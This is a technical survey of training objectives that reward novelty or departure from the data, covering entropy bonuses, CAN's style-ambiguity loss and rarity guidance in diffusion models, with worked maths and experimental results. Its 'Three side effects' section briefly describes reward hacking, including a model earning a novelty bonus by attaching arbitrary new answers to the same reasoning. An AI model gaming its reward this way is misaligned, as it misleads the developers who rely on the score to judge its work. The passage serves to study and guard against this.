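# Training objectives that reward departure from the data distribution, and their side effects

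## What it means to reward departure from the data

Most generative models, the AI systems that write text or produce pictures, learn by imitation. Developers train a neural network on a large collection of examples until it produces similar things about as often as they occur in the collection. The data distribution is the mix of examples in the collection, including how often each kind occurs. Some training objectives include a departure reward, a term that gives a system a higher score for moving away from that distribution or from its own usual behavior. For example, an image generator scores higher when its picture fits no known style, a game-playing agent earns points for reaching a room it has never entered, and a language model earns a bonus for an answer unlike its other answers.

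Developers add rewards for departing from the data to get originality, variety or a wider search for solutions. But only a small fraction of possible departures are good, and a term that rewards difference alone also rewards the bad ones.

### From imitation to reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Imitation training uses real text and computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Over enough text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so avoiding a common phrase raises the loss, as does overusing it. Quality affects the loss only through the choice of texts. Developers usually follow this pretraining with supervised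 fine-tuning, which applies the same loss to a smaller set of exemplary answers and turns the "base" model into an assistant.

Reinforcement learning trains on scores instead of examples. An agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold. With a language model, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is usually the action, and the model is the policy.

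In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Nobody can write such a checker for a poem, so developers train a reward model, a second network that scores outputs in place of a human judge. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. The predicted probability that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so if A scores 2 points higher than B, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 88%.

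### Similarity, spread and distance

To reward difference, a developer has to measure it. One common tool is the embedding, a vector computed from a text or image so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, and of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. So the similarity here mostly reflects shared topic and format, and differences between ideas change it only within a fairly narrow range above about 0.7.

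Entropy measures how evenly a policy π spreads its probability over its options: H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33, and an even spread over N options has log N.

KL divergence measures how far a distribution π is from another distribution π₀: KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The 90% coin is 0.37 nats from the fair one. In language model training, π₀ is normally the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity −KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π₀(y), so a KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a penalty on outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability. If the reference is uniform, the second term is the same for all outputs, and the KL penalty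 equals an entropy bonus up to a constant, as *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out.

### Departure from what?

Departure rewards differ most usefully in their reference point.

| Reference point | What earns the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Output unlike the examples or their known categories | An image that fits no established style |
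| The agent's own past | States or answers it has rarely produced before | A bonus that shrinks with each visit |
| Other samples for the same prompt | Answers unlike the rest of the batch | A penalty for repeating an answer |
| The model's own probabilities | Output that the policy itself finds unlikely | An entropy bonus |

Current language model training mostly uses the approaches in the lower three rows. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists entropy bonuses, visit counts, extra weight on correct answers to which the model gave low probability, and scores for semantic diversity (differences in meaning). It also lists random network distillation, which trains a network to predict a fixed random network's output on familiar inputs, so a large prediction error indicates an unfamiliar input.

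The reference point changes what a model learns. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compares two ways of rewarding novel answers to mathematics problems. The historical bonus gives a reward of roughly 1/√N for an answer that the model has given N times to that question, so the reward falls from 1 the first time to 0.5 the fourth and 0.1 the hundredth. This widens the search during training, but the finished model may still repeat itself. The batch version penalises repeats among answers sampled together, which helps the finished model vary its answers but does not necessarily widen the search.

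Whether an answer earns a reward for departure can depend entirely on what it is compared with. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports that the model Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked to name a cheese, while other models mostly say cheddar. A reward for differing from other models would credit all eight answers, whereas a reward for differing from the other seven samples would credit none.

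Whatever the reference point, the objective usually takes this form:

J(π) = E[task reward] + c · E[departure reward] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

E is the average over prompts and the policy's outputs. The weight c sets how strongly the objective rewards difference, and β sets how strongly it penalizes distance from the reference model. If the departure reward for an output y is −log π(y), its average is the policy's entropy. With c = 0, this is the standard objective that Lambert describes for learning from human feedback, where the penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting too far in pursuit of reward. Some recent training sets β to zero as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the open model families GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

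The last two terms don't necessarily cancel, even though one rewards movement and the other penalizes it, because they can measure different things. For example, a policy can give sixteen different answers to a prompt, all of them likely under the reference model.

### Why developers want these terms

The main reason to reward departure from the data is to counter mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few typical answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

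These figures overstate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and the numbers above show that almost any two answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas score above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported do so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after correcting for the baseline. It's also hard to know how much repetition is normal. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but discarded the pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

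Parikh avoids embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. The census gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree". "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt, compared with 31% of first answers in a survey of people. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers, and when the prompt was only "Pick a word", 46% of answers were "serendipity". Across the 20 categories with human data, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The human data came from American undergraduates who were asked around 2004 to list as many examples as they could, so the comparison is inexact, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the difference in procedure.

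Language models can write more varied text than they usually do. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models and found "light" in more than 40% of every model's poems. The most frequent 1% of content words accounted for 46% to 62% of word occurrences, compared with 25% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. Yet every model rhymed thousands of different words somewhere in its output. If models are already capable of this variety, a reward might bring it out.

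Much of the loss of diversity occurs after pretraining. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that, in two model families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger fine-tuned models wrote less varied ones. They attribute this to fine-tuning data that covers a narrow range of topics and plots, which larger models fit more tightly. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages. After the full sequence, it kept 34% to 38% of the base model's semantic diversity, depending on the training data. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

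Reinforcement learning narrows models too, by a different measure. Song and colleagues counted the distinct final answers that appeared over a whole training run and compared them with the same number of samples from the untrained base model. Training produced fewer distinct answers, even on questions the model had not yet solved, and eventually solved fewer of the training questions than sampling from the base model did. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the objective itself. If a question has ten equally correct answers, the expected reward is the same however the policy divides its probability among them, so the policy has no incentive to restore the balance when one starts to dominate.

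Variety in a model's answers matters for search as well as for taste, because training cannot reinforce a correct answer that never appears. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) describes how a policy that misses the best actions can over-reinforce the best of those it tried, for instance by learning the right format for a wrong answer. Developers also often draw many answers and keep the best, which achieves little if the answers are all the same.

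Two findings weaken the case for a training-time remedy. First, some of the variety that models lose isn't worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues found that narrowing among correct answers made up only 38% of the loss on one programming benchmark, with the rest coming from the removal of wrong answers, though it made up 83% on an instruction-following test. In creative writing, the narrowed models' stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, while versions that had kept nearly all their variety won about half the time. Second, prompting can increase some kinds of variety without further training. Schaeffer and colleagues more than tripled one measure of variety by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

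### Three side effects

Incoherent output no longer makes sense as language, image or purposeful behaviour. A string of random tokens or an image of static is very unlike the training data. In language model training, output can suddenly become incoherent through an entropy explosion, a runaway rise in entropy.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy used in training. Early on, higher proxy scores tend to mean better outputs. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy toward unusual outputs that the reward model rarely saw in its own training, where the scores stop tracking quality. A departure reward deliberately favours unusual outputs, so it can add to this problem.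 The model can also exploit the departure reward itself. For example, it can earn a bonus for new final answers by attaching an arbitrary new number to the same reasoning. Song and colleagues guarded against such "bonus hacking" by applying the training update only to the reasoning before the final answer.

Unsafe behaviour is an action or output that causes harm or crosses a limit the system's designers set. A robot rewarded for novelty might try an untested movement beside a person. A chat model rewarded for varying its replies might comply with a dangerous request instead of refusing it. Unsafe behaviour is distinct from incoherence, because a harmful reply can be fluent and accurate, and a page of gibberish is usually harmless.

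### A worked example

Suppose a model chooses one of 100,010 possible outputs. Ten are sensible and earn a reward of 1, and the other 100,000 are nonsense and earn 0. The objective is expected reward plus λ times entropy, with no KL penalty.

To find the best policy, add a multiplier μ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

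r(y) − λ(log π(y) + 1) + μ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = r(y)/λ plus a constant, so π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/λ). In the example, each nonsensical output gets a weight of 1 and each sensible output a weight of exp(1/λ). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses the same derivation with a KL penalty of weight β and gets π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is the reference model reweighted toward higher-reward outputs.

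| λ | Weight of one sensible output | Probability of a sensible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 485,000,000 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | about 69% |
| 0.2 | about 148 | about 1.5% |

At λ = 0.2, the policy is 148 times as likely to produce any given sensible output as any given nonsensical one. But nonsensical outputs outnumber sensible ones by 10,000 to 1, so most of its outputs are nonsense. The number of outputs of each kind is fixed, while the probability ratio between a sensible output and a nonsensical one is exp(1/λ), so doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 divides that ratio by about 148. Sense and nonsense are equally likely overall when exp(1/λ) equals 10,000, at λ ≈ 0.109. Raising λ from 0.082 to 0.160, slightly less than a doubling, reduces the share of sensible outputs from 95% to 5%.

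Comparing the two policies' scores gives the same result. A policy spread evenly over the ten sensible outputs has 2.3 nats of entropy, and one spread evenly over all outputs has 11.5. Switching from the first to the second loses almost 1 point of reward but gains 9.2 nats, worth 1.84 points at λ = 0.2. An optimiser that produces nonsense is therefore working correctly, because nonsense scores higher under the objective as written.

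Shen derives a general upper bound on the reward lost to an entropy bonus once training has converged. For a single choice, the bound is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of options to best options, which here is the same 9.2λ. In Shen's simulation with 100,000 actions, the bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 actions were good, but not when five or fewer were. So a bonus can help the search even when good options are about as rare as in the example, provided its weight is suited to that rarity.

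Real systems differ from the example in several ways, and the differences don't all shift the result in the same direction. A language model outputs sequences, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an even spread over all 100-token answers has about 1,151 nats of entropy, compared with 11.5 in the example. Far more nonsense would therefore be available to raise a bonus on the entropy of whole answers. Real rewards are also graded and fallible, and some nonsense will score well. Entropy doesn't depend on meaning, so two paraphrases count as different outputs, just as a sonnet and a recipe do.

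However, real training rarely reaches the optimum, and it starts from a pretrained model that already assigns nonsense a very low probability. A KL penalty partly preserves that low probability. With both terms in the objective, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power β/(λ+β), times exp(r(y)/(λ+β)). Suppose the reference model produces nonsense 0.1% of the time, spread evenly over the 100,000 nonsensical outputs, and λ and β are both 0.2. The best policy then produces nonsense about 21% of the time, which is far more often than the reference model but less often than the 98.5% without the penalty.

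## Image generators trained to break with known styles

In *CAN*, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained an image generator called a Creative Adversarial Network (CAN) on paintings and rewarded it for pictures that fit none of 25 known styles. Its images look crude by current standards, but the case is still useful because the objective is simple and the researchers tested the results on people and built a version without the departure reward.

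### Two signals for the generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real training images and generated ones, and outputs the probability that each is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate the two kinds more accurately and adjusting the generator so that its images get higher probabilities. The generator never receives a training image and learns only from the discriminator's output. If training works perfectly, the generated images follow the data distribution. Elgammal and colleagues point out that a generator would do very well under this objective if it only reproduced existing paintings.

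The researchers trained CAN's discriminator on 75,753 paintings from the WikiArt website, each labelled with one of 25 styles, such as Baroque, Cubism or Pop Art. The discriminator's first output is the probability that an image is a real painting from the collection, which the paper calls "art or not art". Its second output is a probability for each style. Training pushes the generator to raise the first output and make the second as even as possible across styles. In terms of the general objective above, the first signal is the task reward and the second is the departure reward. The published objective adds them without a weighting coefficient.

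The departure reward depends on how well a classifier can match an image to a known style, not on how much the image differs from existing paintings. A close copy of an existing painting would receive the full reward if the classifier couldn't match it to a style.

The design follows a psychological theory of taste. Daniel Berlyne argued that art works on people through arousal, meaning how alert or excited they are, and that a work's power to arouse depends mainly on how novel, surprising, complex, ambiguous and puzzling it is. People find too little arousal boring and too much unpleasant, so liking follows an inverted U known as the Wundt curve. Arousal also fades with repetition, and Colin Martindale used this habituation to explain why art keeps changing. In his account, artists have to keep raising the arousal, but they raise it as little as they can because audiences reject large jumps.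 They break with a style when it offers no other way to raise arousal.

CAN follows Berlyne's theory only loosely. Berlyne's ambiguity is a conflict of information or meaning within a work, whereas CAN's loss measures a classifier's uncertainty among art-historical labels. The loss is also lowest when that uncertainty is greatest, not when it is moderate, so only the "art or not art" signal can keep the novelty moderate.

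### The style-ambiguity loss

Elgammal and colleagues rewarded ambiguity by minimising the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the style probabilities, which for K styles with probabilities p₁ to p_K is −Σ (1/K) log p_k. The more obvious method is to maximise the entropy of the style probabilities. Both terms are optimal when every style has probability 1/K, but they differ when the classifier is confident. The table compares them for two styles, where the "push" is how fast each term changes with the classifier's raw score, the number that it converts into a probability.

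| Probability of the likelier style | Entropy | Cross-entropy | Push from entropy | Push from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.31 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 3.45 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

An image that the classifier assigns to a style with 99.9% confidence most needs to change, but the entropy term has little effect on it. The cross-entropy term has its strongest effect on such images, and its loss grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%.

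An entropy bonus penalises KL(p‖u), where u is the uniform distribution over the K styles, while the cross-entropy penalises the reverse, KL(u‖p). KL(p‖u) can't exceed log K, which is 3.2 nats for 25 styles, but KL(u‖p) has no upper bound because it becomes infinite if any style's probability reaches zero.

CAN itself uses a variant that compares each style's probability with 1/K separately:

L = −Σ [(1/K) log p_k + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − p_k)]

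With 25 styles, L is 4.2 when every style has probability 0.04. It rises to 11.9 when one style has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest.

### The experiments with people

The first two of the four experiments used 125 CAN images, 25 Abstract Expressionist paintings, 25 works shown at the Art Basel 2016 fair, and images from an ordinary GAN trained on the same paintings as CAN. In Experiment I, 18 workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk viewed one image at a time, said whether an artist or a computer had made it, and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 5. Each image received ten responses. In Experiment II, questions about liking, novelty, surprise, ambiguity and complexity came before the question of who had made the image, in the hope that people would think harder about that answer.

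| Images | Judged an artist's work (I) | Judged an artist's work (II) | Liking (I) | Liking (II) | Novelty (II) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 53% | 75% | 3.2 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% | 2.8 | 3.23 | 3.08 |
| Abstract Expressionist | 85% | 85% | 3.3 | 3.38 | 3.03 |
| Art Basel | 41% | 48% | 2.8 | 2.95 | 2.69 |

The gap between 53% and 35% is statistically significant, but it doesn't measure the effect of the ambiguity loss. In Experiment I, the ordinary GAN's images were 64 pixels square and CAN's were 256. When Experiment II used a GAN with the same resolution as CAN, the gap fell from 18 points to 10. Even then, only CAN's discriminator had learned to recognise styles. The order of the questions seems to have mattered more than the choice of network, since CAN's figure rose by 22 points between the experiments although its images were the same.

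The machine's images beat the artists' in the Art Basel comparison, but the researchers had excluded artists' works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which could have revealed a human maker. Six of the 25 works also dated from 1989 or earlier. Raters found the Art Basel set the least novel, although the researchers had chosen it to represent the frontier of human creativity. Crowd workers and the art market evidently judge novelty differently. More fundamentally, Elgammal and colleagues concede that a system that copied human art perfectly would do better on the artist-or-computer question than an original one.

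In Experiment III, 21 people rated their agreement with four statements about each image, again from 1 to 5. CAN's images scored 3.3 for looking intentionally composed, 3.2 for visual structure, 2.7 for communicating with the viewer and 2.5 for inspiring them. The Abstract Expressionist paintings scored 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.3, and the Art Basel works scored lower still. The researchers had predicted the opposite order, and they say it is debatable what a higher score means. Although CAN's images scored highest on the last two statements, their averages were below the neutral point of 3.

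Only Experiment IV isolated the departure reward. Art history students compared pairs of images, one from CAN and one from a version whose discriminator learned the styles but whose generator had no ambiguity loss. They chose the CAN image as more novel 59.5% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The paper doesn't report the number of students or pairs, so the margin of error can't be calculated. Taken at face value, the loss modestly increased both novelty and appeal.

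### New styles or images that no classifier can place

Without the ambiguity loss, the network produced recognisable if dreamlike portraits, landscapes, buildings and religious scenes. When the loss was added, recognisable figures disappeared and many images looked abstract. Elgammal and colleagues consider whether this abstraction is originality or a failure to imitate. They argue that the network could imitate, since it produced recognisable figures without the loss, so the abstraction must come from the loss.

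That argument establishes the cause of the abstraction but not that it is a new style. A classifier can be uncertain about an image because it combines several styles, because it belongs to a style the classifier was not trained on, or because it contains too little information to classify. The loss gives the same score in all three cases. Removing the figures may be the easiest of the three ways to produce that uncertainty. Abstract Expressionism, action painting, colour field painting and minimalism together make up under 8% of the training paintings, so most of the evidence for a style comes from pictures of people, places and things.

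The even spread is also an odd target for a new style. Suppose a painting clearly draws on both Cubism and Fauvism, and the classifier gives each a probability of about one half. The entropy is then about 0.69 nats out of a possible 3.2, and the cross-entropy penalty is severe because the other 23 styles have probabilities near zero. New movements usually draw recognizably on earlier ones, and this objective penalizes the generator for showing that influence. *Distribution-Conditional Generation* (2025) also starts from classifiers' tendency to spread probability across classes when an input is unfamiliar, but it conditions each image on a chosen distribution over classes, which need not be even.

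The remaining protection against meaningless images is the "art or not art" signal. It measures only whether the discriminator can tell an image from the training paintings, so the generator is not penalized for flaws the discriminator misses. The signal still matters, however. *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (Broad, Berns and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that reversed it. The experimenters started with a GAN that made photorealistic faces and trained the generator toward images that a frozen discriminator considered fake. The faces became steadily more uncanny until the model suffered mode collapse. A version from before the collapse was picked by hand and used to make a series of artworks, so a person did the job that the "art or not art" signal does in CAN.

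### Fashion, music and the moderate-novelty premise

In *DesIGN*, Sbai, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2018) applied the loss to clothing. Elhoseiny had also worked on CAN. They argued that painting rewards originality but doesn't show whether it can coexist with realism, because very abstract images are acceptable as art. Clothing tests this because a garment still has to be recognizable as one. They trained networks on 4,157 product photographs labelled by garment type and texture, and had Mechanical Turk workers rate 800 images per model, with five ratings per image.

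They also proposed a multi-class version of the loss. CAN's loss treats each category separately, while theirs is the cross-entropy with a uniform distribution over all the categories. The table compares results on the same network architecture and gives ranges where they applied a loss to garment type, texture or both.

| Training objective | Liking | Novelty of shape | Judged a designer's work |
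|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 3.22 | 2.95 | 60% |
| With category recognition only | 3.42 | 3.32 | 53% |
| With CAN's original loss | 3.33–3.47 | 3.23–3.28 | 55–64% |
| With the multi-class loss | 3.49–3.78 | 3.40–3.58 | 61% |

The second and third rows repeat the comparison from Experiment IV in a new domain, where the original loss has no advantage. People liked images made with the original loss about as much as those made without it, and rated them slightly less novel. Images made with the multi-class loss were rated higher for both liking and novelty, although Sbai and colleagues gave that loss five times the weight. They report that changing the weight of the original loss had little influence.

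The last column is a poor measure of quality, since the least-liked model scored almost as well as the best. The scores also depend heavily on the alternatives people are shown. When Sbai and colleagues mixed 500 images from their five best models with 300 real product photographs and asked about 45 people which were real, only 20% of the generated images were judged real.

The same study also bears on the premise that people prefer moderate novelty. Sbai and colleagues plotted liking against novelty and found an inverted U, with the plain GAN scoring high on novelty and low on liking. But their novelty score averages human ratings with the distance between an image and its nearest training images, and these measures disagree. The correlation between distance and rated novelty of shape was −0.71. The plain GAN's images were the farthest from the training data, yet people rated them the least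 novel. The best-liked model had the highest novelty ratings for both shape and texture. The drop in liking at the high-novelty end of the curve therefore comes from distance, which in a weak generator often means visible flaws. The data are compatible with the simpler view that people like novelty and dislike images with obvious defects.

The idea has also been applied to music. Tokui (2020), in *Can GAN originate new electronic dance music genres?*, trained a GAN on drum patterns from nine genres, such as techno and house, and penalised it when a second network could tell the genre. To measure departure, Tokui counted the edits needed to turn one pattern into another. The generated patterns were on average 37 to 47 edits from those of each genre. Random patterns with similar numbers of drum hits were farther away, so the network had learned something about rhythm. Tokui ran no listening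 test, and asks in the paper whether the rhythms are any good. A patent application, *Creative Gan Generating Music Deviating From Style Norms*, describes a stricter method. A program keeps revising a composition until it scores as recognisable music on one index and as outside known styles on another. The composition has to pass both tests, whereas in a summed objective a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on the other.

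*Imaginative Walks* (2021) used the newer StyleGAN architectures to compare an ordinary objective, an improved version of CAN's style-ambiguity loss, and a rival loss based on random walks. The survey collected 2,000 responses per model from 341 workers. More people took images from the random-walk version for real art than images from the other two.

### Style ambiguity in diffusion models

Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. Baker (2024), in *Using Multimodal Foundation Models and Clustering for Improved Style Ambiguity Loss*, applied the loss to diffusion models by training Stable Diffusion 2 with reinforcement learning. Each denoising step is an action, and the reward is the negative cross-entropy between the finished image's predicted style probabilities and an even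 spread across styles. Baker also replaced the style classifier with alternatives that need no new training. One uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare the image with the names of styles. Another groups existing paintings into clusters and measures how close the image is to each cluster's centre.

The reward in this first version had no term for image quality, so quality depended on what the pretrained model had already learned. A follow-up, *Using Style Ambiguity Loss to Improve Aesthetics of Diffusion Models* (Baker, 2024), added one by setting the reward to the ambiguity term plus 0.25 times the CLIP score for how well the image matches the prompt. Baker trained six models with this reward, using three kinds of classifier and two sets of paintings, and a control model with only the prompt-match reward. Paid raters then judged five images from each model.

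Five of the six models scored higher than the control on novelty. The six averaged between 2.68 and 3.12, against 2.76 for the control. Liking ranged from 2.28 to 3.39, against 2.98 for the control, and the model rated most novel was also the least liked. Two of the six produced mostly "abstract noise", which Baker compares to the original CAN images. Raters still scored both as more novel than the control, and liked one of them slightly more, at 3.01. An automated scorer that takes the prompt into account rated the two models much lower, at about −0.9 and −0.8, against 0.85 for the control. Human novelty ratings can evidently rise when a model stops depicting anything, which is a reason not to rely on them as the only evidence of creativity.

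A term that rewards matching the prompt therefore does not guarantee coherence, at least at that weight and with prompts as easy to match as "painting", "drawing" and "art". A later revision, *Style Ambiguity Loss Without Labeled Datasets* (Baker, 2024), evaluated the six types of model on prompts that often named a subject, such as a city or a child. On the automated scorer that takes the prompt into account, the two that used CAN's own kind of classifier averaged −1.26 and −1.55, and one of the CLIP-based models scored lower, at −1.59. In the revision's user study, one cluster-based model had the highest ratings for novelty, surprise, ambiguity and complexity. However, the study had no control trained without the ambiguity loss, and the ratings look unstable, since the type of model that people liked least in the earlier study (2.28) was the one they liked most in the revision (3.38).

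Baker also tried to rebuild CAN from the paper's description, since no official code or trained weights existed, and trained 16 variants with different resolutions, data and settings. On a predictor of human aesthetic ratings, the variants scored between 3.5 and 4.4, compared with 5.1 for the control diffusion model. Their scores also varied very little from image to image, which Baker reads as a sign of mode collapse. The results suggest that the method is hard to reproduce from the paper alone, though this wasn't a replication of the 2017 experiments, because nobody showed the rebuilt images to people.

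More recent systems mostly drop the style labels. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses a vision-language model to steer each image away from conventional designs during generation. The method requires no training and keeps the object valid. *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026) directly rewards low-probability images, which the next section examines.

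Evaluation has also improved. For *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025), which chooses unusual combinations of concepts for an art-making program, 50 people compared images for originality and another 50 compared them for harmony, with each group making 5,000 comparisons. The system matched art students on both measures. Images built from randomly chosen concepts came last on originality.

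## Searching for rare and novel images

The Creative Adversarial Network (CAN) needed a list of known styles to depart from. Later methods for diffusion models instead estimate how common an image is and steer toward uncommon ones. Most of these methods act while a trained model generates images, not during training, but they carry the same risk as a departure reward because steering away from typical images can also produce broken ones. An older approach, from evolutionary computing, keeps a record of what a search has produced and favours results that differ most from it.

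### Steering diffusion models toward rare images

At each step of generation, a diffusion model receives a noisy image x_t and outputs the mean μ and variance Σ of a slightly cleaner one. The sampler then draws

x_{t−1} = μ + √Σ · z

where z is fresh random noise. A well-trained model produces rare images about as rarely as they occur in its data. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, changed this step to get more images from low-density regions, where training images are sparse. Such images are rare but still belong to the data, so this is a milder departure than CAN's.

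The obvious measure of rarity is the probability that the diffusion model itself assigns to an image, but Sehwag and colleagues found that it agreed poorly with other measures. They used a classifier's embeddings instead. For each class, such as "tench" or "bald eagle", they fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the embeddings of its training images. An image's "hardness" is its negative log-likelihood under that distribution. During sampling they used a simplified version, which amounts to half the squared distance from the class's average embedding, plus a constant. The new step is

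x_{t−1} = μ + √Σ · z + αΣg₁ + βΣg₂

The vector g₁ points in the direction that makes the image harder for its own class relative to the other classes. The vector g₂ points toward images that a second classifier, trained on the real images and 1.2 million generated ones, classifies as real. Both vectors have length 1, so α and β set the strength of the push toward rarity and realism, respectively.

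With a large α and no pull, image quality fell, because a badly generated image of a fish is also far from the average fish image. The pull serves the same purpose as CAN's "art or not art" signal. Sehwag and colleagues chose 0.5 for both weights.

The guided images were rarer than those from ordinary sampling on three measures of how isolated an image is from its neighbours. Guidance was also faster, taking 2.78 days on one GPU to generate 5,000 images in the hardest range tested, compared with 16.79 days for ordinary sampling that discards images that are too easy.

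A model with few rare examples to learn from might reproduce them, but two results are good evidence against wholesale copying. The average distance from a guided image to its nearest training image was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real images outside the training set, and Sehwag and colleagues found no copies when they inspected the 500 closest pairs. The distance doesn't measure quality, because a malformed image would also be far from every training image.

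Some of the rarity was superficial. As α rose, the sampler sometimes changed the colours, zoom, viewpoint or background. Any of these changes can move an image's embedding away from the class average while the object itself stays ordinary.

### Minority guidance

*Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) defines rarity by what a diffusion model fails to restore. The method adds heavy noise to a training image, and the model estimates the original in a single step. The best estimate is an average over all the originals that could have produced the noisy image, so common features dominate it. A typical face keeps its pose and general structure, while a face with unusual features tends to have them replaced by common ones. The image's minority score is the distance between the original and the estimate. If the distance is squared error, the score is proportional to the model's error in predicting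 the added noise.

Um and colleagues then sorted the training images into levels by minority score and trained a classifier to predict the level from a noisy image. At each step, the sampler normally follows s(x_t), the model's estimate of the direction in which noisy images become more probable. Minority guidance replaces it with

s(x_t) + w · ∇ log p(level | x_t)

where w is the strength of the guidance and the user chooses a high level to get rare images.

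*Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (2024), which removes the need for an extra classifier, notes that the two earlier methods use classifiers in opposite directions. It describes Sehwag and colleagues' method as class guidance with the sign reversed. This pushes samples away from typical images, and many directions lead away from them. Minority guidance pulls samples toward a group of rare real images, which may be why it works without a separate realism term.

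The table compares the methods on faces (CelebA) and on everyday objects and animals (ImageNet). Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the embeddings of generated images, as a group, are from those of real images, so lower is better. The real images here are the most isolated ones in each dataset. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real images that lie close to generated ones.

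| Data | Sampler | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 75.05 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Faces | Sehwag and colleagues (adapted) | 27.97 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Faces | Minority guidance | 26.98 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 17.41 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | Sehwag and colleagues | 13.43 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | Minority guidance | 13.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

On faces, minority guidance reduced FID by nearly two thirds but lowered precision by 0.08. Rarer output isn't always more varied, however. On bedrooms, FID fell from 62.83 to 41.52, but recall also fell, from 0.16 to 0.10, so the sampler covered fewer kinds of unusual bedroom. FID, precision and recall all improved in the most practical case, a set of 13,640 brain scan images in which the rare ones show degenerative disease.

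### How far the push can go

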